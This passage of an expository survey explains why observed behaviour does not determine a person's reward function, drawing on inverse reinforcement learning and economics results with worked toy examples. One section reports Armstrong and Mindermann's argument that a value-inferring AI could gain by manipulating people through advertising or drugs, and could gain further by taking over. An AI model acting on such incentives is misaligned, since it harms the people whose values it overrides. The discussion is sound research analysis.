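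People who make mistakes reveal more about their values than people who don't, because the decision model assumes a precise formula for how much rarer a mistake becomes as it loses more value. If someone chooses bread only 9% of the time out of habit, that figure measures the habit, and an analyst who reads it as a gap in value is wrong by an amount that the record does not show. The noise parameter β also fixes the unit of measurement, so an observer who knew that the person was Boltzmann-rational but did not know β could recover the ratios of the value gaps but not their sizes.

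### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Applying the test with A(u) and g(u) to Skalse and Abate's classification gives a favourable result for the two noisy models. If the decision model is right, and an AI acts for the person in the same environment with the same discount factor, any reward function that fits the behaviour ranks the AI's options as the true one would. An AI moving the person between the two towns would make the same choices with flat or lopsided rewards. If the person is optimal, a fitting reward function is guaranteed to agree with the true one only on which policies are best, so an AI that cannot carry out a best policy cannot reliably identify the next best.

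Amin and Singh want a reward function that still works when the environment changes. They classify the ambiguity by whether observing behaviour in some environment could resolve it. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same best policies in every environment and with every discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the situation, this happens exactly when one is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Amin and Singh call this difference representational and compare it to counting in dollars or cents. They also treat the constant reward function, which no experiment on a person who decides optimally can exclude, as a representational ambiguity.

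The remaining ambiguity is experimental, meaning that the data fail to separate two reward functions but behaviour in some other environment would. For example, an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations predict the same route from every square in the observed maze. If the experimenter adds walls that make the path to x much longer but leave y close by, only an agent that values y will stop there.

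The same small world can have representational ambiguity without experimental ambiguity. For the optimal person who leaves A and stays in B, every unequal pair of rewards that fits, from (0, 1) to (−2, 70), reduces to (0, 1) after rescaling, so apart from the constant case the ambiguity is all representational. The coin-tossing person's two free numbers, the values of the towns, produce both kinds. Raising both values by 10 adds 1 to every reward, which is a harmless shift. Raising only A's value makes flat rewards lopsided, and this ambiguity is experimental because flat and lopsided rewards predict different behaviour on the last morning before a deadline. In general, one of the n free numbers is a shift and the other n − 1 are not, but Cao and colleagues show that a second, sufficiently different environment can determine those n − 1.

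The ambiguity from redistribution matters when the odds change. If the chance of being stranded rises from 0.2 to 0.5, driving on is worth −5 to the driver who dreads the roadside and 2.5 to the one who doesn't mind it. The ambiguity from potential shaping matters when the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate prove that, after either change, the recorded behaviour is not enough to guarantee finding even the best policy.

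Amin and Singh call representational ambiguity superficial, and it is for predicting one person's choices. For other uses, the units and the zero point can matter a great deal. Suppose the person in the two towns could also leave both for good, and an analyst scores leaving as 0 by convention. If each day in either town has a reward of −1, the best plan is to leave at once, but if the reward is 1, the best plan is never to leave. The shift from −1 to 1 would be harmless only if the analyst also added it to the score for leaving, and a record of someone who has never had that option cannot determine that score. Multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number is harmless until an AI has to divide a budget between two people. If it adds up their rewards, it will favour someone whose rewards it measures in cents over someone whose rewards it measures in dollars.

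## What stays undetermined when the way people decide is also unknown

The analyst of the two towns knew how the person decided, how heavily they discounted the future and how likely each outcome was. Nobody who studies real people knows all this. Economists ran into this problem early because their models must specify how far ahead people look, why their choices vary from day to day and what they expect to happen.

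### Discounting, taste shocks and the reference option

Magnac and Thesmar worked out how much an economist must assume before choices determine preferences. In their model, a person chooses among K options in each of two periods. The economist knows the probability of every choice in every observed situation x and the odds with which each choice leads to each new situation. If γ is the discount factor, the utilities of option i and option K satisfy

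u_i(x) − u_K(x) = q_i(x) − γ [E(V | x, i) − E(V | x, K)]

Option K is the reference option, and E(V | x, i) is the expected value of next period's situation after choosing i. The term q_i(x) is the total advantage of option i over option K, counting both the present and the future. The economist calculates it from the choice probabilities and an assumed distribution G of the random shocks to the person's tastes. If the shocks are logit, q_i(x) is the log-odds of i against K. To calculate V, the economist needs next period's choice probabilities, G, and an assumed value for the reference option next period.

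Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 2 shows that once the economist fixes γ, G, and the reference option's utility now and value next period, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. Fixing them differently gives another set that fits equally well, so the economist cannot tell from the data whether the assumptions were wrong.

For example, suppose a student stays in school with probability 73%, and the future after staying is worth 2 more than the future after leaving. With logit shocks, staying has a total advantage of 1. If γ = 0, the student ignores the future, so school itself must be worth 1 more to them than leaving. If γ = 0.9, the future accounts for 1.8 of the advantage, so school itself must be worth 0.8 less than leaving, and the student stays for the sake of what follows. Magnac and Thesmar credit the economist Charles Manski with the general result that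 for any model of a person who looks ahead, there is a model of a person who considers only the present and makes the same choices.

If the job market changed so that finishing school no longer improved their prospects, the short-sighted student would still stay 73% of the time, but the far-sighted one would stay only 31%. The future advantage of 2 also depends on the value the economist assumes for the reference option. If the economist raises that value next year by 3 for students who leave, the advantage becomes −1, and the far-sighted student's inferred enjoyment of school becomes 1.9.

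The distribution of taste shocks matters even when choices have no future consequences. Magnac and Thesmar require the shocks to average zero and to have a continuous distribution, but they leave its shape open. Someone might like fruit better than cake by 0.5 on average, but feel a pull of 1 towards cake on 73% of days and a pull of 2.7 towards fruit on the other 27%. The pulls average out to zero, and the person takes cake 73% of the time. (Blurring the two pulls slightly makes the distribution continuous without changing any choice.) Yet if this person had to be served the same snack every day, fruit would be the better one. An analyst who assumes logit shocks rules such a person out, and so can conclude from the 73% that cake is better on average.

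Economists often add that choices end on a known date, or that one option is irreversible. Magnac and Thesmar show that neither assumption solves the problem, because the economist must still assume the reference option's utility in every period. (The final days helped in the two towns because rewards stayed the same from day to day and the analyst knew the discount factor.)

Records that pool different people are even harder to interpret. Suppose a canteen's customers take cake 73% of the time, and nobody records who took what. Every customer might take it 73% of the time, or half might take it 96% of the time and the other half, who are indifferent, 50%. Magnac and Thesmar study two hidden types of people over two periods, with γ, G and the reference option fixed. They find that the economist can still choose one type's behaviour almost arbitrarily and adjust the other type's to fit the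 data.

### Preferences and beliefs

Magnac and Thesmar also assume that people have perfect expectations: their beliefs about what each choice leads to match the true probabilities. They call this a strong assumption. It lets the economist infer people's beliefs from the observed frequencies of outcomes, and without it beliefs become another unknown.

Choices depend on beliefs and preferences only in combination. A person weights the value of each outcome by the probability they assign to it, so a change in the probabilities can cancel a change in the values. In the earlier example, a driver low on fuel values getting home at 10, being stranded at −20 and refuelling at 8 in total. If she wrongly believes that the risk of being stranded is 5%, driving on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 to her. A second driver values getting home and refuelling the same way and knows that the risk is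 20%, but she enjoys a night by the roadside and values it at 2.5. Driving on is also worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 8.5 to her. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they both drive on 62% of the time. An AI that knew the true risk should refuel for the driver with the false belief and drive on for the other.

The same behaviour can even fit two opposite reward functions if the beliefs attributed to the person also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which only one possible pair of cards in Bob's hand can beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She can call, which ends the hand and pays the winner, or fold. She calls. Two explanations fit her choice, and their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the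 money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument covers everything that turns a person's values into behaviour, including false beliefs, biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. They call this the planner, or decision model. The observer again knows the environment and the person's policy exactly.

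A decision model p maps a reward function R to a policy p(R). According to Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R there is a decision model p such that p(R) = π. The proof chooses the model that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Someone with this decision model would act the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour can't reveal what they want.

When the analyst knew the decision model, a complete record from a world with n situations and k actions left n numbers free. If the model is also unknown, Theorem 1 implies that all n × k rewards are free. In the two towns, that means four free numbers instead of two.

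The decision model in the proof is absurd, but more believable ones also leave values undetermined. The person who takes the cake 73% of the time does so with log-odds of 1, and at least four explanations predict exactly that.

| Decision model | Value of cake minus value of fruit | Log-odds of cake |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational and more reliable, β = 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
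| Reversed, β = −1: takes the worse option more often | −1 | −1 × −1 = 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1, with a temptation of 1.5 towards cake | −0.5 | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 |

A host with only this guest to please should serve cake if the guest is either of the two ordinary Boltzmann-rational people, and fruit if the guest is reversed or tempted. With a second guest who prefers fruit by 0.7, a host who adds up the two guests' values should serve cake only if the first guest has β = 1 and no temptation. Varying temptation alone lets any value gap v fit the first guest's choices, because a temptation of 1 − v brings the total to 1. The dieter from earlier, with a gap of −2 and a temptation of 3, is one example.

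Ordering a snack for tomorrow separated the dieter from the cake lover only because the analyst assumed how each of them discounted tomorrow's rewards. When ordering ahead, the dieter chose cake 43% of the time, a log-odds of −0.3. A cake lover for whom tomorrow's cake has an advantage of 0.9 would order cake just as often if the wish to seem virtuous when ordering ahead counted 1.2 against it. Any further record of behaviour can be explained in this way by adding to the decision model.

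A Bayesian analyst cannot avoid the problem either. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over decision models p. The formula gives no answer until the analyst supplies P(p), the prior probability of each decision model. If the analyst starts with equal odds on the ordinary β = 1 person and the reversed one, the odds will still be equal after 10,000 choices, because both explanations assign the same probability to every choice. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

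### How much ignorance can cost

Someone who knows nothing about a person's reward function might still hope to find a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever the person wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ruled this out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for an AI that receives a reward signal which something may have distorted in any way at all. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to an AI that sees only a person's behaviour, which is a distorted version of the best behaviour for that person. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the total reward that the best policy would earn minus the total that π earns. For any policy π,

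max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

The right-hand side is half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function whose best and worst attainable totals, M and m, are furthest apart, so that the largest possible regret is M − m. If the AI's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R the same policy earns −V and the best policy earns −m, so the AI's regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret.

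Suppose there is one guest and two snacks, and the preferred snack is worth 1 and the other −1, but the host doesn't know which is which. A host who serves cake risks a regret of 2. A host who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way, which is half the maximum, and no strategy guarantees less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar theorem for any sufficiently rich set of possible reward functions. In its example, an AI moves between two situations without knowing which one gives the reward. The best it can do is alternate, which loses half the attainable value.

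These are worst-case bounds that depend on treating R and −R as equally open possibilities, so they would not apply to a host who could rule out the reversed guest. They matter for an AI that is supposed to do better for people than people do for themselves, but not for one that only predicts or imitates a person, because all the pairs that fit predict the same behaviour.

Such an AI may also have a reason to manipulate people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one that can either leave a person alone or change them, for instance with manipulative advertising or drugs, so that they act to maximise some other function. The new behaviour fits both a person whose values the AI has overridden and one who really wants the new things under the new circumstances. Suppose the AI gives the second reading a probability of only 1%. If it leaves the person alone, they score 5 on either reading. If it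 changes them, they score 4.5 on the first reading and 100 on the second, because the AI chose a function that is easy to satisfy. The average is 0.99 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 5.5, so the AI changes the person. If the person makes mistakes, the AI has a further incentive to take over, because a version of them that pursued their original values without mistakes would also score higher.

### Simplicity as a way to choose

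Scientists can usually still learn despite results like Theorem 1 because they prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity could pick out the right pair of decision model and reward function. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A simplicity prior gives longer programs less weight, usually halving the weight with each additional bit.

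They construct three pairs that fit any policy π and that nobody would accept as a description of a person:

- The person wants nothing, and the decision model returns π regardless. The reward function is zero everywhere.
- The person wants only to do what they do. The reward function is the earlier one that rewards whatever the person does and nothing else, and the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
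- The person hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A person who always leaves town A and stays in B might be indifferent to both towns, might love leaving A and staying in B for its own sake, or might hate both actions and always do what they hate. An AI that assumed the person wanted only to do what they already do would preserve all their mistakes, while one that assumed they hated everything they do would try to have them act differently in every situation.

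A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy when we add one instruction that applies the decision model to the reward function. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs. If the added instructions take at most c bits in total, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits (Proposition 7).

The reversed guest is an example of a different construction, which starts from the true pair. For any decision model p, −p is the model that reverses the sign of the reward function and then applies p. Feeding −R into −p reverses the sign twice, so −p(−R) = p(R). The pair (−p, −R) therefore predicts the same behaviour as (p, R), and by Proposition 8 the two have comparable complexity. Because their predictions agree in every environment, watching the person somewhere else does not remove this ambiguity,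 though it is the remedy for what Amin and Singh call experimental ambiguity. Putting up walls in the maze will not show whether the agent likes square x and plans well or hates it and plans as badly as possible.

Control engineers usually describe an autopilot as minimising a cost, where an IRL researcher would describe it as maximising a reward. A program that looks for the smallest number can be as short as one that looks for the largest, so the program's length is little or no help in telling whether a high number means that something is good or bad for the person.

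Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the degenerate pairs remain simple under measures that count running time as well as length. The pair with zero reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself, because its decision model never uses the reward function. The other two pairs could be slower. Choosing the action with the highest reward, for example, means running the whole policy once for every available action if each reward is computed separately. To avoid this, they let the decision model read the program that computes the reward, detect that it is a wrapper around a policy, and run the policy once. They only sketch the proof for these two pairs.

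Limiting the complexity of the decision model alone or the reward function alone does not exclude all three degenerate pairs, because one has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple decision models. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

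### Proof, convention and conjecture

Theorem 1 and the half-maximal regret bound are proved, as is the fact that the degenerate and sign-reversed pairs fit the policy. None of these results depends on how simplicity is measured.

Propositions 7 and 8 depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which converting one pair into another takes few bits, and they define this as a language whose constant c is intuitively low enough. A NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) noted that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound, but the later version still gives no number.

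The size of the constant c matters because a simplicity prior depends on absolute differences in length. If c is 20 bits, Proposition 7 allows the intended pair to be the shortest of all, with the degenerate pairs 20 bits longer. The prior would then favour the intended pair over each of them by about a million to one, and Occam's razor would work, except perhaps against the sign-reversed pair. But Proposition 7 also allows the intended pair to be 1,000 bits longer than the degenerate ones, in which case the prior would effectively rule it out.

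Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the intended, or "reasonable", pair is longer. By this they mean a pair that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. They give three arguments of varying strength for the conjecture.

One argument that the intended pair is longer than a degenerate one is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify the size of every such effect. But the policy also specifies these effects, since it includes what the person would pay after seeing any given number. A degenerate pair has to contain the same policy, so the argument shows that the intended pair is long, but not that it is longer than a degenerate one.

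A better argument is that calling something a mistake adds information that is missing from the policy. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Other research has found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Describing a pair that matches human judgement may therefore require specifying whose judgement, and when. One NIPS reviewer objected that the draft did not justify assuming that the bias information stays complex even given the policy, but raised their score after reading the explanation.

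Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one. This is weak evidence that no simple way exists, because a theory can be simple and still be hard to find.

Whether the conjecture holds depends on the internal structure of the shortest program for a person's behaviour. If the program represents goals and pursues them with limited memory and attention, the intended pair might take almost no extra bits to specify, because the program would already contain it. If the program consists of many interacting parts, none of which is clearly a goal or a limitation, specifying which parts count as values takes additional bits. The conjecture remains open because nobody has such a program.

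### Why physics and everyday life seem to manage

Observations also don't determine how to divide the world into physical laws and starting conditions. An empty starting condition, together with a law that lists every event in history, would explain all the observations. Simplicity still seems to serve physicists well, but a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any division that gives the right predictions. An AI meant to help someone needs the reward function by itself, so simplicity's success in physics doesn't show that it is enough for inferring values.

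Physicists need to separate laws from conditions correctly when they ask what would have happened under other conditions. They can often create those conditions, for instance by dropping a ball from a different height, and a law that only lists past events then makes a wrong prediction. The equivalent experiment on a person would change their values while keeping their way of deciding the same, which nobody knows how to do.

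In ordinary life, though, people seem to infer each other's values quite well. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to humans as much as to machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong develops this reply in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He agrees that a human observer in the poker example could find out what Alice wants by noticing how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But there could also be an Alice who wants love and behaves in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. People dismiss her because she doesn't fit their assumptions about what humans are like.

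Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people's assumptions about one another are similar enough for an AI to extract and use. A commenter objects that extracting these assumptions is no easier than the original problem, because the AI must learn them by observing people's judgements of each other's values, which may also contain mistakes. If Carol concludes that Alice wants money, the AI needs to know whether Carol would still think so with more time and information, and that requires a model of how Carol makes decisions. Armstrong concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but he doesn't think either task is hopeless.

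The theorems count only behaviour as data, which leaves one more way around them. Two programs can produce the same behaviour in different ways, and simplicity might be a better guide to the program than to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but someone reading the code can see that only the first describes an Alice who is trying to win.

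That reading relies on the labels in the code. If a variable called "chance of winning" actually tracked the chance of losing, the reader would get Alice's wishes backwards. A brain has no labels, so someone must first establish what its parts represent. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of a human brain would help, or whether one would also need a function that turns the model into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases.

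Armstrong's own proposal for such a function starts from people's mental models of real or imagined situations, in which they label some outcomes as better than others. He constructs preferences from these labels. The commenter who had doubted his optimism calls this the most promising approach to learning values, but thinks it is hard to decide which labels belong to the person. When Alice thinks about Bob, her brain contains a model of him, including his likes and dislikes, and an AI that collected every label in her brain would count Bob's wishes as hers.

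## Which questions have an answer without knowing the exact values

An analyst who cannot determine someone's reward function can often still answer the question that prompted the analysis. In the earlier rebate example, the government could predict that its scheme would work because both possible discount factors, 0.6 and 0.9, were above 0.5. Similarly, the analyst can work out the answer under each reward function that fits the record and check whether the answers agree.

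If the analyst allows any decision model, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, and the answers these functions imply will rarely agree. So suppose again that the analyst knows how the person decides and how heavily the person discounts the future.

### A bonus and a closed road

For the person who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to stay in their town or move to the other, the reward functions that fit include the flat one, which gives every choice −0.69, and the lopsided one, which gives 9.31 for leaving A, −9.69 for leaving B, 0.31 for staying in A and −0.69 for staying in B. An employer might start paying the person a bonus of 1 for each morning they stay in A, or the road between the towns might close, so that anyone who sets out for the other town ends up back where they started.

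| | Leaves A, flat rewards | Leaves A, lopsided rewards | Leaves B, flat rewards | Leaves B, lopsided rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bonus of 1 for staying in A | 16% | 16% | 67% | 67% |
| Road closed (tries to leave) | 50% | 99.99% | 50% | 0.01% |

Under the lopsided rewards, leaving A immediately brings 9 more than staying, but it leads to a town whose discounted value is 9 lower. The bonus does not change this balance, so both reward functions predict that the person stays in A 84% of the time. If the road is closed, setting out from A still brings the extra 9 but no longer leads anywhere worse, so someone with lopsided rewards would set out almost every morning.

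### Predicting behaviour after a reform

Economists call a question about behaviour under changed conditions a counterfactual. In 2010 Victor Aguirregabiria showed that choices between two options, up to a known end date, determine how a person would respond if a known amount were added to a reward. In 2014 Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki extended this to people who look ahead forever, as did Norets and Tang. Both pairs also showed that choices generally do not determine how people respond when the transition probabilities change. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, then derived a condition that covers nearly every change economists study. They start from the equation

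r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γT_a)(I − γT_J)⁻¹

Here r_a lists the reward of option a in each situation, T_a holds the probabilities of moving between situations under a, and J is the reference option. The economist can calculate A_a and b_a from the record, the discount factor and the distribution of taste shocks, which leaves r_J as the only unknown on the right. In the two towns, with staying as the reference option, b_a is zero and the equation becomes

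reward for leaving A = 10 × reward for staying in A − 9 × reward for staying in B

with a matching equation for leaving B. The lopsided rewards satisfy it, since 10 × 0.31 + 9 × 0.69 = 9.31, and so do the flat ones.

Suppose a reform turns each r_a into H_a r_a + g_a, where the matrix H_a rescales the old rewards and g_a adds known amounts. The reform may also change the transition probabilities, which turns A_a into Ã_a. The new rewards must satisfy an equation of the same form:

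H_a r_a + g_a = Ã_a (H_J r_J + g_J) + b̃_a

The new choice probabilities follow from b̃_a. Replacing r_a with A_a r_J + b_a leaves the unknown r_J multiplied by H_a A_a − Ã_a H_J. The economist can therefore predict the new behaviour without knowing r_J if and only if

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every option a other than J

A bonus of a known amount always passes this test, because it does not change the matrices and g_a does not appear in the condition. Closing the road fails the test, because A_a contains 10s and −9s before the closure and becomes the identity matrix afterwards. Changing the discount factor also changes A_a, so it generally fails too.

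An economist can predict the effect of removing an option without knowing a person's exact values, as long as the remaining options lead where they did before. Someone who takes cake 67% of the time, fruit 24% and bread 9% will take cake 73% of the time when there is no bread. Adding an option is harder, because its rewards must be a weighted average of the existing options' rewards, with known weights, and its transition probabilities must be the same weighted average of theirs. A plate of half cake and half fruit might qualify, but a snack unlike any the person has tried would not. An AI that creates new options for people, instead of choosing among familiar ones, faces this harder case.

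Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in 10 from selling the equipment. Economists rarely have data on these amounts, so they usually assume that either the sale value or the fixed cost is zero. Both assumptions reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly. The table compares them for a firm that is outside the market when demand is low.

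| | True values | Sale value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred sale value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Inferred cost of entry | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering now | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Chance after a subsidy of 0.9 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance after a 10% cut in the cost of entry | 80% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Change in the firm's value after the 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

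The true entry cost is 9, so a 10% cut is worth 0.9 and the two policies are the same. But an economist who sets the sale value to zero infers that the firm is paid 0.5 to enter, and so predicts that a 10% cut will shrink this payment and discourage entry. An economist who sets the fixed cost to zero infers that the cut is worth 11.35 per entry, and predicts that the firm will repeatedly enter and leave to collect it.

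When a reform fails the test, the economist can add assumptions. Answering one question may take fewer of them than identifying all the rewards, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015) point out in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, an earlier version of the same work. In the two towns, two numbers are free. Knowing how much better it is to stay in A than in B would still leave one number free, but it would be enough to predict what happens when the road closes.

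Passing the test also requires the analyst to know the bonus in the right units. In the two towns, a bonus of 1 means one unit on the scale set by the noise in the person's choices, so an employer who pays in dollars needs to know what a dollar is worth on that scale. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated this conversion in a study of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. From the landowners' responses to changing crop returns, they inferred that one unit of reward was worth about $734 an acre. Data on land prices led them to reject the usual assumption in such work, that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost. Yet with or without that assumption, the model predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns. The predictions differed for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and sometimes even the direction of the response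 differed.

### Predicting whether people are better off

Policymakers usually want to know both how people will respond to a policy and whether it will make them better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues measure how much better off people are by the change in the value of being in each situation, and prove that identifying this change takes more than identifying behaviour. Both are identified for a bonus of a known amount. The bonus for staying in A raises the value of living in A by 4.77 and of living in B by 4.01, under both the flat and the lopsided rewards.

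Doubling every reward is different. Both reward functions predict that the person will keep tossing a coin, but someone in A loses 6.93 under the flat rewards and gains 3.07 under the lopsided ones. Behaviour depends only on how the options compare with one another, while the gain or loss from doubling depends on how good or bad life was to begin with. So a model that correctly predicts what people will do after a change may still be wrong about whether the change is good for them, which is a serious limitation for an AI meant to benefit people.

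### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas warned that decision rules fitted to past behaviour can fail when policy changes, a point now known as the Lucas critique. An analyst who knew only the coin-tossing rule would predict that the person stays in A half the time after the bonus, but the correct figure is 84%. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions. Its effect depends on investors' preferences for trading, so knowing how they trade now is not enough to predict it.

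The usual response is to work with preferences, which a reform is supposed to leave unchanged. The two towns show that this can fail when the data do not identify the preferences. The lopsided rewards come from assuming that being in A is worth 10 more than being in B with the road open. If the road had been closed when the record was made, the same assumption would have given 0.31 for both actions in A, so the lopsided rewards depend on the old road as well as on the person. They predict correctly for the bonus, where the road stays open. After the road closes, they can predict much worse than the coin-tossing rule, which remains exactly right if the person is really indifferent.

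### Learned rewards in new environments

Machine-learning researchers ask the same question when they train an AI on a reward function inferred elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues say a use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if it passes the earlier test with A(u) and g(u). They recommend describing the ambiguity and checking whether the use tolerates it, instead of adding assumptions until only one reward function is left, as many researchers do.

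By this standard, the question of which policy to choose in a new environment usually has no answer. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make it unanswerable. They measure how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1. After such a change, the reward functions that fit a record always include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. The driver who is low on fuel shows why. At the recorded 20% risk of being stranded, driving on must be worth 4 on average. Rewards of 1,005 for getting home and −4,000 for being stranded satisfy this, and so do −995 and 4,000. If the risk rises to 21%, driving on is worth about −46 under the first pair and 54 under the second. Refuelling is worth 8, so it is the better choice under the first pair, while driving on is better under the second.

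Nobody would attribute such rewards to a driver. If no outcome can be worth more than 20 or less than −20, the possible pairs of rewards range from 10 for home and −20 for being stranded to 0 for home and 20 for being stranded. At a 21% risk, driving on is then worth between 3.7 and 4.2, so refuelling is better whichever pair is right. Bounding the rewards in this way helps to reconcile Skalse and Abate's theorem with a more encouraging one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a sufficient condition under which a reward function learned from one person carries over to small changes in the environment. They work with a bounded set of reward functions and attach rewards to actions instead of outcomes, while Skalse and Abate do neither.

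Rolland and colleagues look for new environments in which every reward function that fits the data gives the best policy. They study people who maximise causal entropy and whom the analyst has watched in at least two environments. Their condition is that watching someone in the new environment would not narrow the set of fitting reward functions any further, which they express in terms of matrix ranks. The closed road fails this condition, because watching the person there would separate the flat rewards from the lopsided ones.

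In one experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 100 squares while wind from one of four directions pushes it an extra step. No number of demonstrations can identify its reward function. For example, if the agent enjoyed a north wind, its choices would not show it, because they do not affect the wind. But after four demonstrations, each with a different pattern of winds, the inferred rewards also produced the best policy for other patterns. The result is similar for the economists' firm when demand becomes equally likely to be high, medium or low. All three versions of its costs predict that it enters the market 87% of the time, because the firm cannot influence demand and the economist knows what each level of demand is worth to it.

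Not knowing whether the agent likes a north wind starts to matter if an AI can choose the weather or move the agent to a windier place. The agent never had that choice, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about what it would prefer.

These results assume that the analyst knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider limited data. They call a reward function ε-transferable to a set of environments if the policy it recommends falls short of the best by at most ε in each of them. They show that conditions which guarantee exact transfer can be useless in practice. In their example, a person gets a reward of 1 in a good situation and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, their actions don't affect what happens next. In the second, one action taken in the bad situation makes them slightly more likely to stay there.

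With exact policies, these two environments determine the reward function up to a constant. But if the action raises the chance of staying in the bad situation from 25% to 26%, the person will avoid it 50.2% of the time, and someone with the opposite rewards will avoid it 49.8% of the time. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of observed choices. An analyst with less data might infer the opposite rewards, and an AI trained on those would steer the person away from the good situation in a third environment where actions matter a great deal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged in each one.

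### Acting on an identified set

An AI that knows only a set of possible reward functions can still act when the same action is best under all of them. For example, if the risk of being stranded is 21%, it can refuel the car without knowing how the driver feels about being stuck at the roadside. How often this works depends on which reward functions the analyst includes. In this example, they agree on the best action if rewards are limited to between −20 and 20, but not if rewards can be in the thousands. If the set also includes the negative of every reward function, as it does when the decision model is unknown, they will almost never agree. Waiting for agreement is not necessarily safe, because the car may run out of fuel.

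When the best action differs across the possibilities, the AI can choose the action with the smallest maximum loss, where loss is measured against the better choice. Suppose the risk of being stranded rises to 50%. Driving on is now worth anything from −5 to 10, while refuelling is still worth 8. The driver loses at most 2 if the AI refuels but could lose 13 if it drives on, so this rule favours refuelling. The drawback is that the AI will also refuel every time for a driver who loves nights by the roadside.

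The AI can also ask her, and the set shows which question is worth asking. At a 50% risk, driving on beats refuelling only if she values being stranded at more than about 14.7, so the AI needs to know only whether she does. At a 21% risk it has no reason to ask, because no answer within the limits would change what it does. Her reply is further data, and the AI needs a decision model to interpret it. If she says she would love a night by the roadside, she may be serious or joking.

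## Data and assumptions that separate values from errors

Any addition to a record of behaviour helps separate a person's values from their errors only when combined with an assumption. For example, watching the person in a new place helps only if we can assume that their values are the same there.

### A second environment

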